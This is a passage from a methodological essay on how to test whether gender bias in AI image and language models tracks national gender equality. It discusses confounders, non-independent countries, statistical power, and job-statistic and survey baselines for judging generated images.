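If the training data correlated with the search results at only 0.70, the expected correlation would fall to 0.28. A study would need about 98 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak, compared with 47 for a correlation of 0.40. These figures are rough, partly because the 0.80 correlation comes from comparing social categories rather than countries.

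By this estimate, the chain alone would be unlikely to produce correlations as strong as the CLIP audit's −0.62 to −0.84. Chance could explain some of the excess, since the audit compared only nine regions. The test photographs could also explain some of it, because they came from the same kind of Google search that Vlasceanu and Amodio found to vary with inequality, although the audit searched for "man" and "woman" separately.

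## Ruling out other explanations for a correlation between countries

Suppose a study of 50 countries finds a correlation of −0.50 between a model's gender bias and the Global Gender Gap Index (GGGI). Inequality may have reached the model through its training data, but the same correlation could appear even if gender equality had no effect. For example, richer countries might have different pictures online, or the 50 countries might provide much less independent evidence than 50 unrelated countries would.

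### Wealth as a common cause

A confounder influences both of the things a researcher is comparing. Wealth is an obvious candidate, because richer countries tend to score higher on the index and have more professional photography and more people online. If wealth affects both equality and the pictures, the two can correlate even if neither affects the other.

A partial correlation estimates what remains among equally wealthy countries:

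r(be.w) = (r(be) − r(bw) × r(ew)) / √((1 − r(bw)²) × (1 − r(ew)²))

Here b is bias, e is equality and w is wealth. If bias correlates at −0.50 with equality and −0.70 with wealth, and equality correlates at 0.60 with wealth, the partial correlation between bias and equality is (−0.50 + 0.42) / 0.57 = −0.14. Controlling for wealth therefore removes most of the apparent relationship between bias and equality.

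This doesn't prove that equality is irrelevant. If women's employment makes a country richer, and richer countries post more pictures of women at work, then equality affects the pictures partly through wealth, and adjusting for wealth removes part of a real effect. A study should therefore report the correlation with and without the adjustment. Wealth can also hide a tendency for bias to fall as equality rises. Napp found stronger career and science stereotypes in the text of richer countries, which would work against that tendency.

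### Large economies dominate the captions

A model's training data may also cover some countries more than others. In *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), the number of captions about a country in Re-LAION2B-en, an English-language training set, correlated at 0.84 with the size of that country's economy but only 0.27 with its income per person. Adjusting for income per person therefore does little to adjust for the amount of training data.

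India and China have very large economies but fairly low GGGI scores, while Iceland has the highest score and a tiny economy. If the amount of data about a country depends mainly on the size of its economy, it may be only weakly related to gender equality, and so a less likely confounder than wealth per person. A researcher can check this by counting captions for every country in the study.

The count of images for each country should include only pictures of people. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M for country names and found "China" most often, but only 23% of those images showed a person. Some of the others may show products or porcelain. The United States came third in total mentions but first in images with people.

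### What English-only filtering removes

Developers often keep only images with English captions, which changes what the model learns about the world as well as which languages it understands. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training contrastive models on three versions of a web dataset: one with only English captions, one with captions in all languages, and one with the same images as the second but every caption translated into English. They trained three models on each version, with the same design and amount of training.

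Comparing the first version with the third shows the effect of the missing images, because both use only English text.

| Test | English captions only | All images, translated captions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing household objects around the world | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Recognizing landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Naming a photograph's country after 25 examples per country | 23.2% | 36.5% |
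| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only model misidentified Iran's Milad Tower as Canada's CN Tower. It recognized 62.4% of the objects in the highest-income homes but only 29.9% in homes with monthly incomes of up to $200. With the translated data, this difference narrowed from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so the English filter explains only a small part of the gap.

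A model can look less biased for a country if it often fails to recognize the jobs in that country's photographs, just as it can when prompted in a language it barely understands. For example, a model might have a stereotype gap of 0.10 on photographs where it recognizes the job and no gap on the rest. If it recognizes the job in 60% of one country's photographs and 30% of another's, the measured gaps will be 0.06 and 0.03. With a measure that ignores the direction of the gap, poor recognition could instead make the model look more biased, because random errors tend to increase the measured gap.

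To adjust for this, a researcher can test how well the model recognizes ordinary objects from each country, such as stoves and toothbrushes. Using its accuracy on pictures of workers would be a mistake, because failing to recognize female engineers is part of the bias under study.

Pouget and colleagues did not measure gender bias, but their paired models would be useful for studying its source. If local inequality reaches a model through local websites, bias should track the index more closely in the model trained on all languages. If the correlation comes mainly from what English speakers write about other countries, it should be stronger in the English-only model.

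### Better recognition in less equal regions

Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, showed six models of the kind people use as chatbots 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories and asked where each picture came from. The models were right 27.7% of the time on average. Accuracy differed widely between regions, but the pattern wasn't simply that the models knew the West best.

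| Region | Correct without options | Correct with five random options |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1% | 85.5% |
| North America | 41.9% | 80.2% |
| North Africa | 31.9% | 78.9% |
| Western Europe | 30.9% | 77.5% |
| Middle East | 29.3% | 77.1% |
| Northern Europe | 25.3% | 79.4% |
| Central Africa | 11.8% | 68.2% |
| Central America | 11.1% | 68.0% |

South Asia, one of the lowest-scoring regions on the GGGI, had the highest accuracy. Northern Europe includes several of the most equal countries, but its accuracy without options was below average. If poor recognition increased measured bias, bias would be higher for Northern Europe than for South Asia, the opposite of the pattern expected if bias tracked gender inequality. Unequal recognition alone therefore seems unlikely to explain a correlation between bias and the index in these models, although it could in an older model such as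 CLIP.

The high score for South Asia is partly misleading. The models predicted India, the United States and Brazil too often, and a model that often predicts "India" will get many Indian photographs right even if it recognizes little in them. A control for recognition should therefore also include how often the model predicts each country for photographs from elsewhere.

### Fifty countries as seventeen observations

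Most statistical tests assume that each country provides separate evidence. But Norway and Sweden have similar histories, institutions and languages, so adding Sweden to a study that already includes Norway provides little new evidence. When both bias and equality are similar among neighbours like these, a correlation across dozens of countries can come from differences between only a few groups of them.

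For groups of equal size, a common approximation gives the effective number of countries:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c(b) × c(e))

Here m is the number of countries in each group, and c(b) and c(e) measure, from 0 to 1, how similar the countries in a group are on bias and on equality. With 50 countries in groups of five and a similarity of 0.7 on both, the formula gives 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.49), or about 17 independent countries. A correlation must exceed 0.28 to be significant with 50 independent countries, but 0.48 with 17.

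Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, used simulations to show how often treating nations as independent produces false results. They gave 236 simulated nations two variables that had no effect on each other but clustered among neighbours. A test at the 5% level should find a relationship in about 5% of such datasets. When the clustering was strong, an ordinary regression found a relationship in 77% of them.

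Adjusting for continent lowered the false-positive rate only to 35%, because countries on the same continent still vary in how close they are to each other. Adjusting for the average among countries within 2,000 km lowered it to 6%, but missed too many real correlations of 0.3. Models in which closer countries are more similar found more of the real correlations, but still had a false-positive rate of 23%.

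Countries can also resemble each other because of shared ancestry, as Spain and its former colonies do. In those simulations, the ordinary regression was wrong 36% of the time, and the only models that solved the problem accounted for how closely the countries' languages are related.

Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries. After they adjusted for geography and language, six were compatible with no relationship, and some had shrunk by about half. They mostly reanalysed the simplest version of each result, so the original studies' more detailed analyses could still be right. But six of 12 is enough to make an unadjusted correlation between bias and equality unconvincing. Only 8% of the 50 most-cited articles on cultural values included any such adjustment.

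Researchers disagree about whether to make these adjustments by default. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) uses simulations to show that they can remove statistical bias, have no effect or introduce bias, depending on what causes the similarity between countries. For example, if one country copies its neighbour's parental leave law and more women then work in both, the resemblance is part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Claessens and colleagues, replying to a similar commentary by Akaliyski, say that it overstates the potential problems. Still, both sides want researchers to state what they think causes what. For a study of gender bias, adjusting seems the safer starting point, because neighbouring countries share websites, advertising and languages whatever their laws on equality.

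AI models add another kind of dependence between countries when they mistake one for another. When the models that Kadiyala and colleagues tested misidentified the country in African photographs, they often answered "India". If a model treats pictures from several African countries as Indian, those countries' bias scores are partly repeated measurements of its associations with India.

### Cheese consumption as a check

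Critics of the gender-equality paradox argue that researchers can also mistake the influence of Western culture for that of equality. In the studies that *Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox* reanalyses, almost any variable with higher values in the West correlated with gender differences about as well as equality did. Adjusting for cultural regions weakened the link with equality, and in some cases removed or reversed it.

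A simple check is to replace the equality index with something that is higher in the West but shouldn't affect gender bias, such as cheese consumption per person. If cheese consumption predicts the model's bias as well as the GGGI does, the original correlation is poor evidence that gender equality affects the bias.

### Opposite patterns between and within countries

A correlation between countries can also mislead when applied to smaller groups. In this example, the invented countries Arda and Corvia each have half their population in cities.

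| Place | Equality score | Model's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Arda: cities | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Arda: countryside | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **Arda: average** | **0.85** | **0.12** |
| Corvia: cities | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Corvia: countryside | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Corvia: average** | **0.65** | **0.22** |

Bias falls as equality rises across the countries, but within each country it rises with equality. This could happen if city businesses post more stereotyped advertising and something else, such as foreign news coverage, raises the model's bias for all of Corvia.

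In Corvia, the bias is worse in the cities, although women are least equal in the countryside. A charity that knew only the national averages might expect the opposite. Drawing conclusions about smaller groups or individuals from such averages is called the ecological fallacy. The national averages are still correct and are enough to support a claim about countries, but they can't show which women in Corvia the model represents worst, or whether greater equality would reduce the bias.

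Such differences within countries are likely to be large. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies of cultural values, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, from 32 countries and regions. Differences within countries accounted for 79–84% of the variation. For acceptance of unequal power, differences between seven broad occupational groups accounted for about half of the variation, so a lawyer in Shanghai may have more in common with a lawyer in Manhattan than with a local construction worker.

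These are mainly work values, so the percentages may not apply to attitudes towards women. The data were also averages for groups of survey respondents, which hide differences between people in the same group, so the share of variation within countries is probably even higher among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which country explained 1–7% of the variation in survey answers.

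Differences within a country can also help to test the tracking claim. A researcher could name Mexico's 32 states in prompts, or collect photographs from each, and compare the model's bias with women's share of local jobs. The calculation uses each state's distance from the national average:

bias(state) − bias(Mexico) = β × (inequality(state) − inequality(Mexico)) + error

Comparing states within Mexico rules out national laws and anything else that affects the whole country equally. The earlier study of English tweets made a similar comparison between US states. However, richer and poorer states still differ in ways that need adjusting for, and the test can't find any relationship if the model produces the same picture for different states, such as Oaxaca and Sonora.

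### Too few countries, too many comparisons

To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% level, a study needs roughly this many independent countries:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is about 85. If the countries cluster as in the earlier example, the study would need about 250, far more than the 145 economies in the latest GGGI. Modelling the similarities between countries recovers some of the lost power, but the simulations by Claessens and colleagues used 236 nations. A weak correlation could be real but impossible to establish from one comparison of the world's countries.

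Small studies also exaggerate the correlations they find. With nine regions, as in the CLIP audit, the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 is about 12%. An estimated correlation must exceed 0.67 to be significant, so any significant estimate would be more than twice the true value.

Choosing among the eight equality scores described earlier is only one way to get a false result. A researcher who can also choose among three yearly editions of each score, four bias measures and three word lists has 8 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 288 possible comparisons. If bias were unrelated to equality, on average about 14 of these would be significant at the 5% level, about seven of them in the direction expected if bias tracked equality. Choosing between photographs and country names as well doubles these numbers. Even an honest researcher can be misled, because it is easy to find good reasons for an index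 after seeing that it gives a significant correlation.

Preregistration prevents much of this by making researchers publish their choices before they run the model. They can then also run all 288 comparisons and show how the results are distributed. If 200 of them suggest that bias tracks national gender equality, the finding doesn't depend on one lucky combination of choices, though the 200 results overlap too much to count as separate confirmations. If nobody knows which measure will work, researchers can choose it using half of the countries and test it on the other half. They should keep neighbouring countries in the same half, or the second test will partly repeat the first.

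### A study that could separate the explanations

A persuasive study would cover as many countries as possible and fit a preregistered model such as:

bias = α + β × inequality + γ × income + δ × data + η × recognition + u + error

Income is measured per person, data is the number of training images that show people from the country, and recognition is the model's accuracy on ordinary objects. The term u is the part of a country's bias that it shares with its neighbours and with countries that speak related languages. If bias tracks the national index, β should be positive.

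The researchers would need several AI models, including some with public training data, because outsiders can't count the captions used to train a closed model. Models that all learned from LAION would not be independent tests. The researchers would learn more about where the bias comes from by comparing a pair like those in *No Filter*, one trained only on English captions and the other on captions in all languages.

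The best evidence would come from changes over time, because a country's geography and colonial history stay the same while its gender equality changes. Researchers could train the same type of model on web pages from two different years. Comparing an old commercial model with a new one would not work, because developers change much more than the data. Continuing to train an existing model on newer data takes less computing than training a new one, and took less than a tenth as much in one comparison by Pouget and colleagues. But their English-only models never fully caught up after later training on global data, so traces of the older data might remain here too.

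A new law could provide a natural experiment. Suppose one country introduces a quota for women in parliament and a similar neighbour doesn't. Between the two models, women's share of the generated images of legislators rises from 15% to 30% for the first country and from 16% to 20% for the second. The estimated effect of the quota is the difference between the increases:

(30 − 15) − (20 − 16) = 11 percentage points

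The neighbour's increase accounts for changes that affected both countries, such as a general rise in pictures of women online. One pair could still differ by chance, so the researchers would need to find the same pattern after quotas in several regions. They would also need to test other jobs, because if women's share rose only among legislators, the change would reflect who sits in parliament and the model's stereotypes about engineers and nurses would remain.

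## Using job statistics and local surveys as benchmarks instead

Comparing a model's bias with the Global Gender Gap Index (GGGI) can show only whether bias rises as equality falls. Even the GGGI's economic subindex groups doctors with engineers and nurses, so it can't be compared directly with a model's results for doctors alone. A local baseline, such as women's share of a country's doctors, measures the same thing as the model's figure for that job, so it also shows how far the model is from reality and in which direction.

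Women's share of a single job can differ widely between countries. In 2023, women were more than 70% of doctors in Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania and Romania but about 25% in Japan and Korea, according to the OECD. An image generator that showed equal numbers of female and male doctors for every country would understate women's share by at least 20 percentage points for Latvia and overstate it by about 25 for Japan.

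The excess of men is their share of the images minus their share of the job. If this excess is close to zero in every country, the model only reproduces each country's job market. If it grows as gender equality falls, the model's images are more unequal than reality in places where women are already worse off.

### Thirteen generators and 75 jobs

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Juan Manuel Contreras asked each of 13 commercial image generators for one picture of each of 75 jobs. The prompts were in English and named no country. The table compares men's share of the 965 resulting images with their share of workers in the same jobs.

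| Jobs | US data | Global data | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male-typed | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Female-typed | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Across all the jobs, men's share of the images correlated at 0.87 with the US data and 0.89 with the global data. Much of that correlation comes from choosing jobs at opposite extremes. Within each group of jobs, the correlation with the US data was only 0.39 to 0.55, so the generators distinguished nurses from mechanics much better than one male-typed job from another.

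Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, because they showed about 12 points more men than the US data in male-typed jobs and 8 points more than the global data. He also writes that they showed 5.6 points fewer men than the US data in female-typed jobs, but they actually showed more, 22.5% compared with 17.0%. The generators showed more men than the US data in all three groups, and the largest excess, 18.5 points, was in jobs without a strong stereotype. This looks more like a tendency to draw men by default than an exaggeration of existing stereotypes.

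The benchmark is also less reliable than official statistics, because Contreras had four language models look up the labour figures and took the median of their answers. He works for Aymara, which makes the testing software. No prompt named a country, so he compared one set of pictures with two benchmarks, which can't show whether the generators depict countries differently.

### The same pictures judged against four countries

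To rank the generators, Contreras measures how far men's share is from an even split, both in the images (p_M) and in the labour data (p_L):

amplification = ((p_M − 0.5) / (p_L − 0.5) − 1) × 100

A positive score means that the images are more lopsided than the job. The next table takes a hypothetical generator that produces 70% men when asked for doctors and scores its images against real figures from four countries. The US figure comes from *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*. The English figure comes from *Seeing Is Believing?* and covers specialty doctors in the National Health Service. The Latvian figure is rounded from the OECD's "over 70%" women.

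| Country | Men among doctors | Excess of men in the images | Amplification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 75% | −5 points | −20% |
| United States | 62% | +8 points | +67% |
| England | 47% | +23 points | −767% |
| Latvia | 30% | +40 points | −200% |

The same pictures show a smaller gender imbalance among doctors than Japan has and a larger one than the United States has. The formula gives misleading scores for England and Latvia. Most doctors there are women, so the pictures reverse the actual imbalance, yet the score is strongly negative, which would normally mean that the generator had reduced the bias. The score also becomes extremely large in magnitude when a job is close to an even split, as in England. The simple excess in percentage points avoids both problems.

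Averaging the scores also hides errors. Google's Imagen 4 Fast scored +0.6% against the US data, but this is the average of +22% for male-typed jobs and −21% for female-typed ones. The generator showed about 7 points too many men in both groups, which the formula counts as amplification in the first and reduction in the second. Against the global data, the combined score was −2.0%. This change from slight amplification to slight reduction means little, because changing one of the 25 pictures of male-typed jobs would move the combined score by about 6 points.

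### Which doctors, and which cleaners?

Even within one country, a job can have several defensible benchmarks. *Generative AI in Medicine* compares AI-generated images of doctors in 19 specialties with data on practising physicians and on residents, who are still in training. The images significantly under-represented women in 6 specialties compared with physicians and in 12 compared with residents. The appropriate benchmark depends on whether the images are meant to show today's profession or its next generation.

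Job titles also rarely match official categories. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of 20 jobs with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Averaged over the jobs, the share of women in the images was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in US labour data, and the third generation was worse than the first. Women made up 8–20% of the images for "cleaner", but US statistics split that job into janitors (about 29% women) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89%). Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%, which gives a shortfall of 26 to 38 points. The shortfall would be 9 to 21 points against janitors alone and about 69 to 81 against housekeepers.

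The gap runs in the same direction whichever category Gupta and Brown use, but its size depends mostly on that choice. Some of the shortfall may also come from DeepFace, the software that labelled the images. In the earlier test on cricketers, it mislabelled about a quarter of the women from the Global North. Gupta and Brown found that its labels matched a human reviewer's 96% of the time, but they checked only 50 images.

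These choices matter even more in comparisons between countries, because statistical offices may group jobs differently. Researchers should use the same international job classification for every country, where the data allow, and drop ambiguous job titles such as "cleaner".

### German and Finnish statistics

*BAFIS* is one of the few image studies to use a national baseline from outside the English-speaking world. It ran the MAGBIG list of occupations through five generators in German and English, compared the results with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency, and found no increase in bias relative to those figures. In technical and engineering jobs, all the generators except Playground v2.5 showed a smaller share of men than the real workforce.

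However, the researchers could match occupations to the statistics only by broad sector, so too many men in one job could cancel out too few in another. The German prompts also included feminine titles such as *Buchhalterin*, and the published sector figures seem to include the resulting images. Women made up 30% of the people in construction and maintenance images from German prompts, compared with 14% from English ones. If feminine titles produced a quarter of the German images, and all of those showed women, women's share of the rest would be about 6%. When given ordinary masculine titles in German, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced images of men more than 80% of the time. The finding of no amplification is therefore weak evidence about what a German user would get by typing the masculine *Buchhalter*.

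A Finnish comparison has a clearer design. In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) sorted occupations into five groups by the share of their workers in Finland who are women. They collected four images of each occupation from DALL-E 3 and four from Ideogram, and 602 of these images were usable.

| Women's share of the job in Finland | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL-E 3's images |
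|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60–90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40–60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10–40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's share falls within the Finnish range in every group, while DALL-E 3's is far below it in all but the last. The prompts were in English and did not mention Finland, so Ideogram's result shows only that its usual output happens to fit Finnish statistics. The ranges are also so wide that 61% and 89% would both have counted as a match in the second group.

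Matching job statistics did not remove the stereotypes. In Ideogram's images, 45% of the men had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with 19% of the women. The women were also more likely to be smiling (75%, compared with 33% of the men), a difference for which job statistics provide no benchmark.

Studies of DALL-E 3 also conflict. It produced almost no women in gender-balanced jobs in the Finnish test, but about equal numbers of women and men overall in *BAFIS*. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* found that 78% of DALL-E 3's adult critical care physicians were women, compared with 27% in US data. Differences in the jobs tested can't explain all of this. OpenAI may have changed how DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts between the tests, or the rewriting may work differently in ChatGPT, which the Finnish researchers used. Researchers comparing countries should therefore collect all their images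 through the same service within a few days.

### Asking residents who does the work

Official statistics don't cover everything a model might stereotype. They include little about who cooks at home, and many countries publish no figures for individual jobs. Kazemi and colleagues, a team based mainly at the World Bank, therefore surveyed residents, recruiting 205 people in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States through Facebook advertisements. Participants rated who currently does 12 jobs and 10 household tasks, rather than who should, on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

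The researchers put the same questions to eight language models. Then, without mentioning gender, they asked the models for scripts and stories about people such as an Indian doctor. They scored each main character −2 for a man, +2 for a woman and 0 if the gender was unclear. Some of the scripts were meant for images, but the models produced only text, so the study doesn't show what an image generator would draw.

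The general-purpose models' direct answers correlated with the local survey at 0.81 on average, but the characters in the scripts and stories shifted towards men by 0.72 points. The stories made women's usual roles much more male. The average for "playing with children", for example, went from +1.31 in direct answers to −0.52 in the stories. Seven of the 22 roles moved the other way, including some of men's usual roles, which became slightly less male. Legislator, for example, went from −1.44 to −0.66.

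The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. The researchers converted the average scores into approximate percentages of men.

| Country and language | Men in direct answers | Men in scripts and stories | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 51% | 84% | −1.36 |
| Nigeria, Yoruba | 39% | 72% | −1.27 |
| Kenya, Swahili | 47% | 62% | −0.64 |
| United States, English | 41% | 51% | −0.44 |
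| Nigeria, Hausa | 41% | 50% | −0.39 |
| Kenya, English | 45% | 51% | −0.37 |
| Nigeria, English | 43% | 51% | −0.30 |
| India, English | 47% | 51% | −0.23 |

After correction for multiple tests, the three largest shifts are clearly significant, the American one is borderline and the rest are not significant.

These results count against a simple link with national equality. Nigeria has one index score, but the results for its two languages differ by 0.88 points, more than the 0.72 points between Hindi in India and Swahili in Kenya. The English rows are hard to interpret because men's share of the stories is 51.3% for all four countries. Either naming the country made no difference on average, or the researchers used one pooled figure for all four, in which case these rows can't show how the stories differ between countries.

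Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models learned the shift from films and television, where earlier studies found about three men for every woman. UlizaLlama3 was the only model that shifted towards women (+0.26), and its developers had trained it further on Swahili conversations, many of them with pregnant women and new mothers. This is a borderline result from one model, but it fits the evidence from image models that gender associations follow the training data.

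Part of the overall shift may come from the scoring. A direct answer such as "most often women" could score +1, but a character could score only −2, 0 or +2. When the researchers scored both on those three values, the shift fell to −0.54, with a p-value of 0.053 in their strictest test. The Hindi and Yoruba results are more convincing, since all six models tested in each of those languages shifted towards men.

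### When the survey and the statistics disagree

To check the survey, Kazemi and colleagues compared its ratings of the 12 jobs with official data. The two correlated at 0.95 in the United States but only 0.42 in India. Within India, the correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs such as doctor and engineer, but −0.01 for informal work such as farming to feed one's own household.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to labour surveys, which tend to undercount women's informal work. If they are right, a model that matched India's official figures would leave out many women who work. But the residents could also be wrong about who does these jobs, and the correlation doesn't show which source is mistaken. The figure for formal jobs is also uncertain because it comes from only about six jobs. If there were six, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.28 to 0.99.

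The survey respondents were not a random sample of their countries either. Facebook users tend to be younger, more urban and better educated, and only 47 people answered in Hausa, fewer than a quarter of them women. The Nigerian respondents may resemble the country's AI users, which makes their answers a reasonable benchmark for what users expect but a weaker one for what Nigerians in general believe. The American survey had only 30 participants, so it is mainly useful as a check on the method.

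A regional image test could use official data as the baseline for formal jobs and a survey as the baseline for household tasks and informal work. Where both exist and differ by 20 points, a model whose result falls between them has not clearly made an error.

### Mirroring the country or showing an even split

Even with a perfect baseline, someone must still decide whether a model's images should match the profession or show equal numbers of men and women. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated ophthalmologists were men, compared with 73% of real ones in the United States and 71% in Canada. The images showed slightly too many women to match the profession but far too few for an equal split.

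The best argument for mirroring is that people learn about places from pictures. If an illustration shows a half-female parliament in a country with few female legislators, a student is misled and may not realize that women there are excluded from power. Mirroring also respects differences between countries. In Latvia, an even split would underrepresent women in a profession where they are the large majority.

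The main argument for parity is that someone who requests "a doctor" isn't asking about statistics. A woman can be a doctor in Japan as well as in Latvia, and a model that mirrors each country will show the fewest women to users where women have the fewest opportunities. Pictures can also influence those opportunities. In the hiring experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio, balanced search results made participants about 25 points more likely to choose a woman for an unfamiliar job. Parity also has the practical advantage of not depending on statistics that undercount women's work.

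A third position is that users should get what they consider appropriate. In *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) studied these preferences in 719 Americans. Participants first estimated how many out of ten people in various groups were men or women, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the purpose. Each then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of ten people from one group, such as CEOs, nurses or thieves, and chose the most appropriate. The pictures ranged from no women to all women.

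| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Exactly the proportion they believed to be real | 26% |
| Only the more common gender | 14% |
| A majority of the less common gender | 12% |
| An even split | 5% |

Most of the others chose a picture with the more common gender in the majority, but not in exactly the proportion they had estimated. Many were off by only one person in ten and may have forgotten their earlier estimate. Women and men responded similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. For CEOs, however, participants wanted about 14 percentage points fewer men than they believed there were.

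The experiment is good evidence that few Americans want an exact even split in pictures of groups. It gives less support to using official statistics as the target, because participants' choices matched their own beliefs. They thought about 20% of CEOs were women. Richter and colleagues give a figure of about 10% for the 500 largest US companies, while women are 31% of all chief executives in the labour data that Gupta and Brown use. If people form their beliefs partly from biased images, a model that follows those beliefs could reinforce them. Richter and colleagues say that preferences don't settle what is ethically right, and residents of Kenya or India might choose differently.

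Most people also ask for one picture at a time, and a portrait of one person can't match a benchmark such as 30% women. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, found that the newer generators GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 mostly produced balanced groups of software engineers, but mostly men when the picture showed one person. A generator like this would pass a test that used only group pictures, yet a teacher who used it to put one portrait on each slide could end up with a course full of men. Regional tests therefore need prompts for both groups and single people.

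The target a model is given affects how well it fits a country. When Kazemi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to balance representation across genders, the correlation between its stories and the local surveys fell from 0.45 to −0.22, because the model overshot towards women. Telling models to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably bring them closer to the survey.

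Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, propose letting users choose the target. A user can request equal shares, national or global statistics, or a custom mix. A language model then finds the figures and writes prompts in those proportions, and the system records the target and its sources so that others can check the result. This suits both a charity that wants equal numbers on a recruitment poster and a newspaper that wants an accurate illustration. However, Nizam and Davis tested the system mainly on skin tone. Developers would also still have to choose a default for users who don't set a target.

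Matching local statistics seems the better default when a prompt asks what a real group in a named country looks like, and showing equal numbers of women and men seems better when it asks for an unspecified person. Researchers can test a model without choosing between these targets. If they publish women's share of the images for each job and country next to the local baseline, readers can judge the results against either one.
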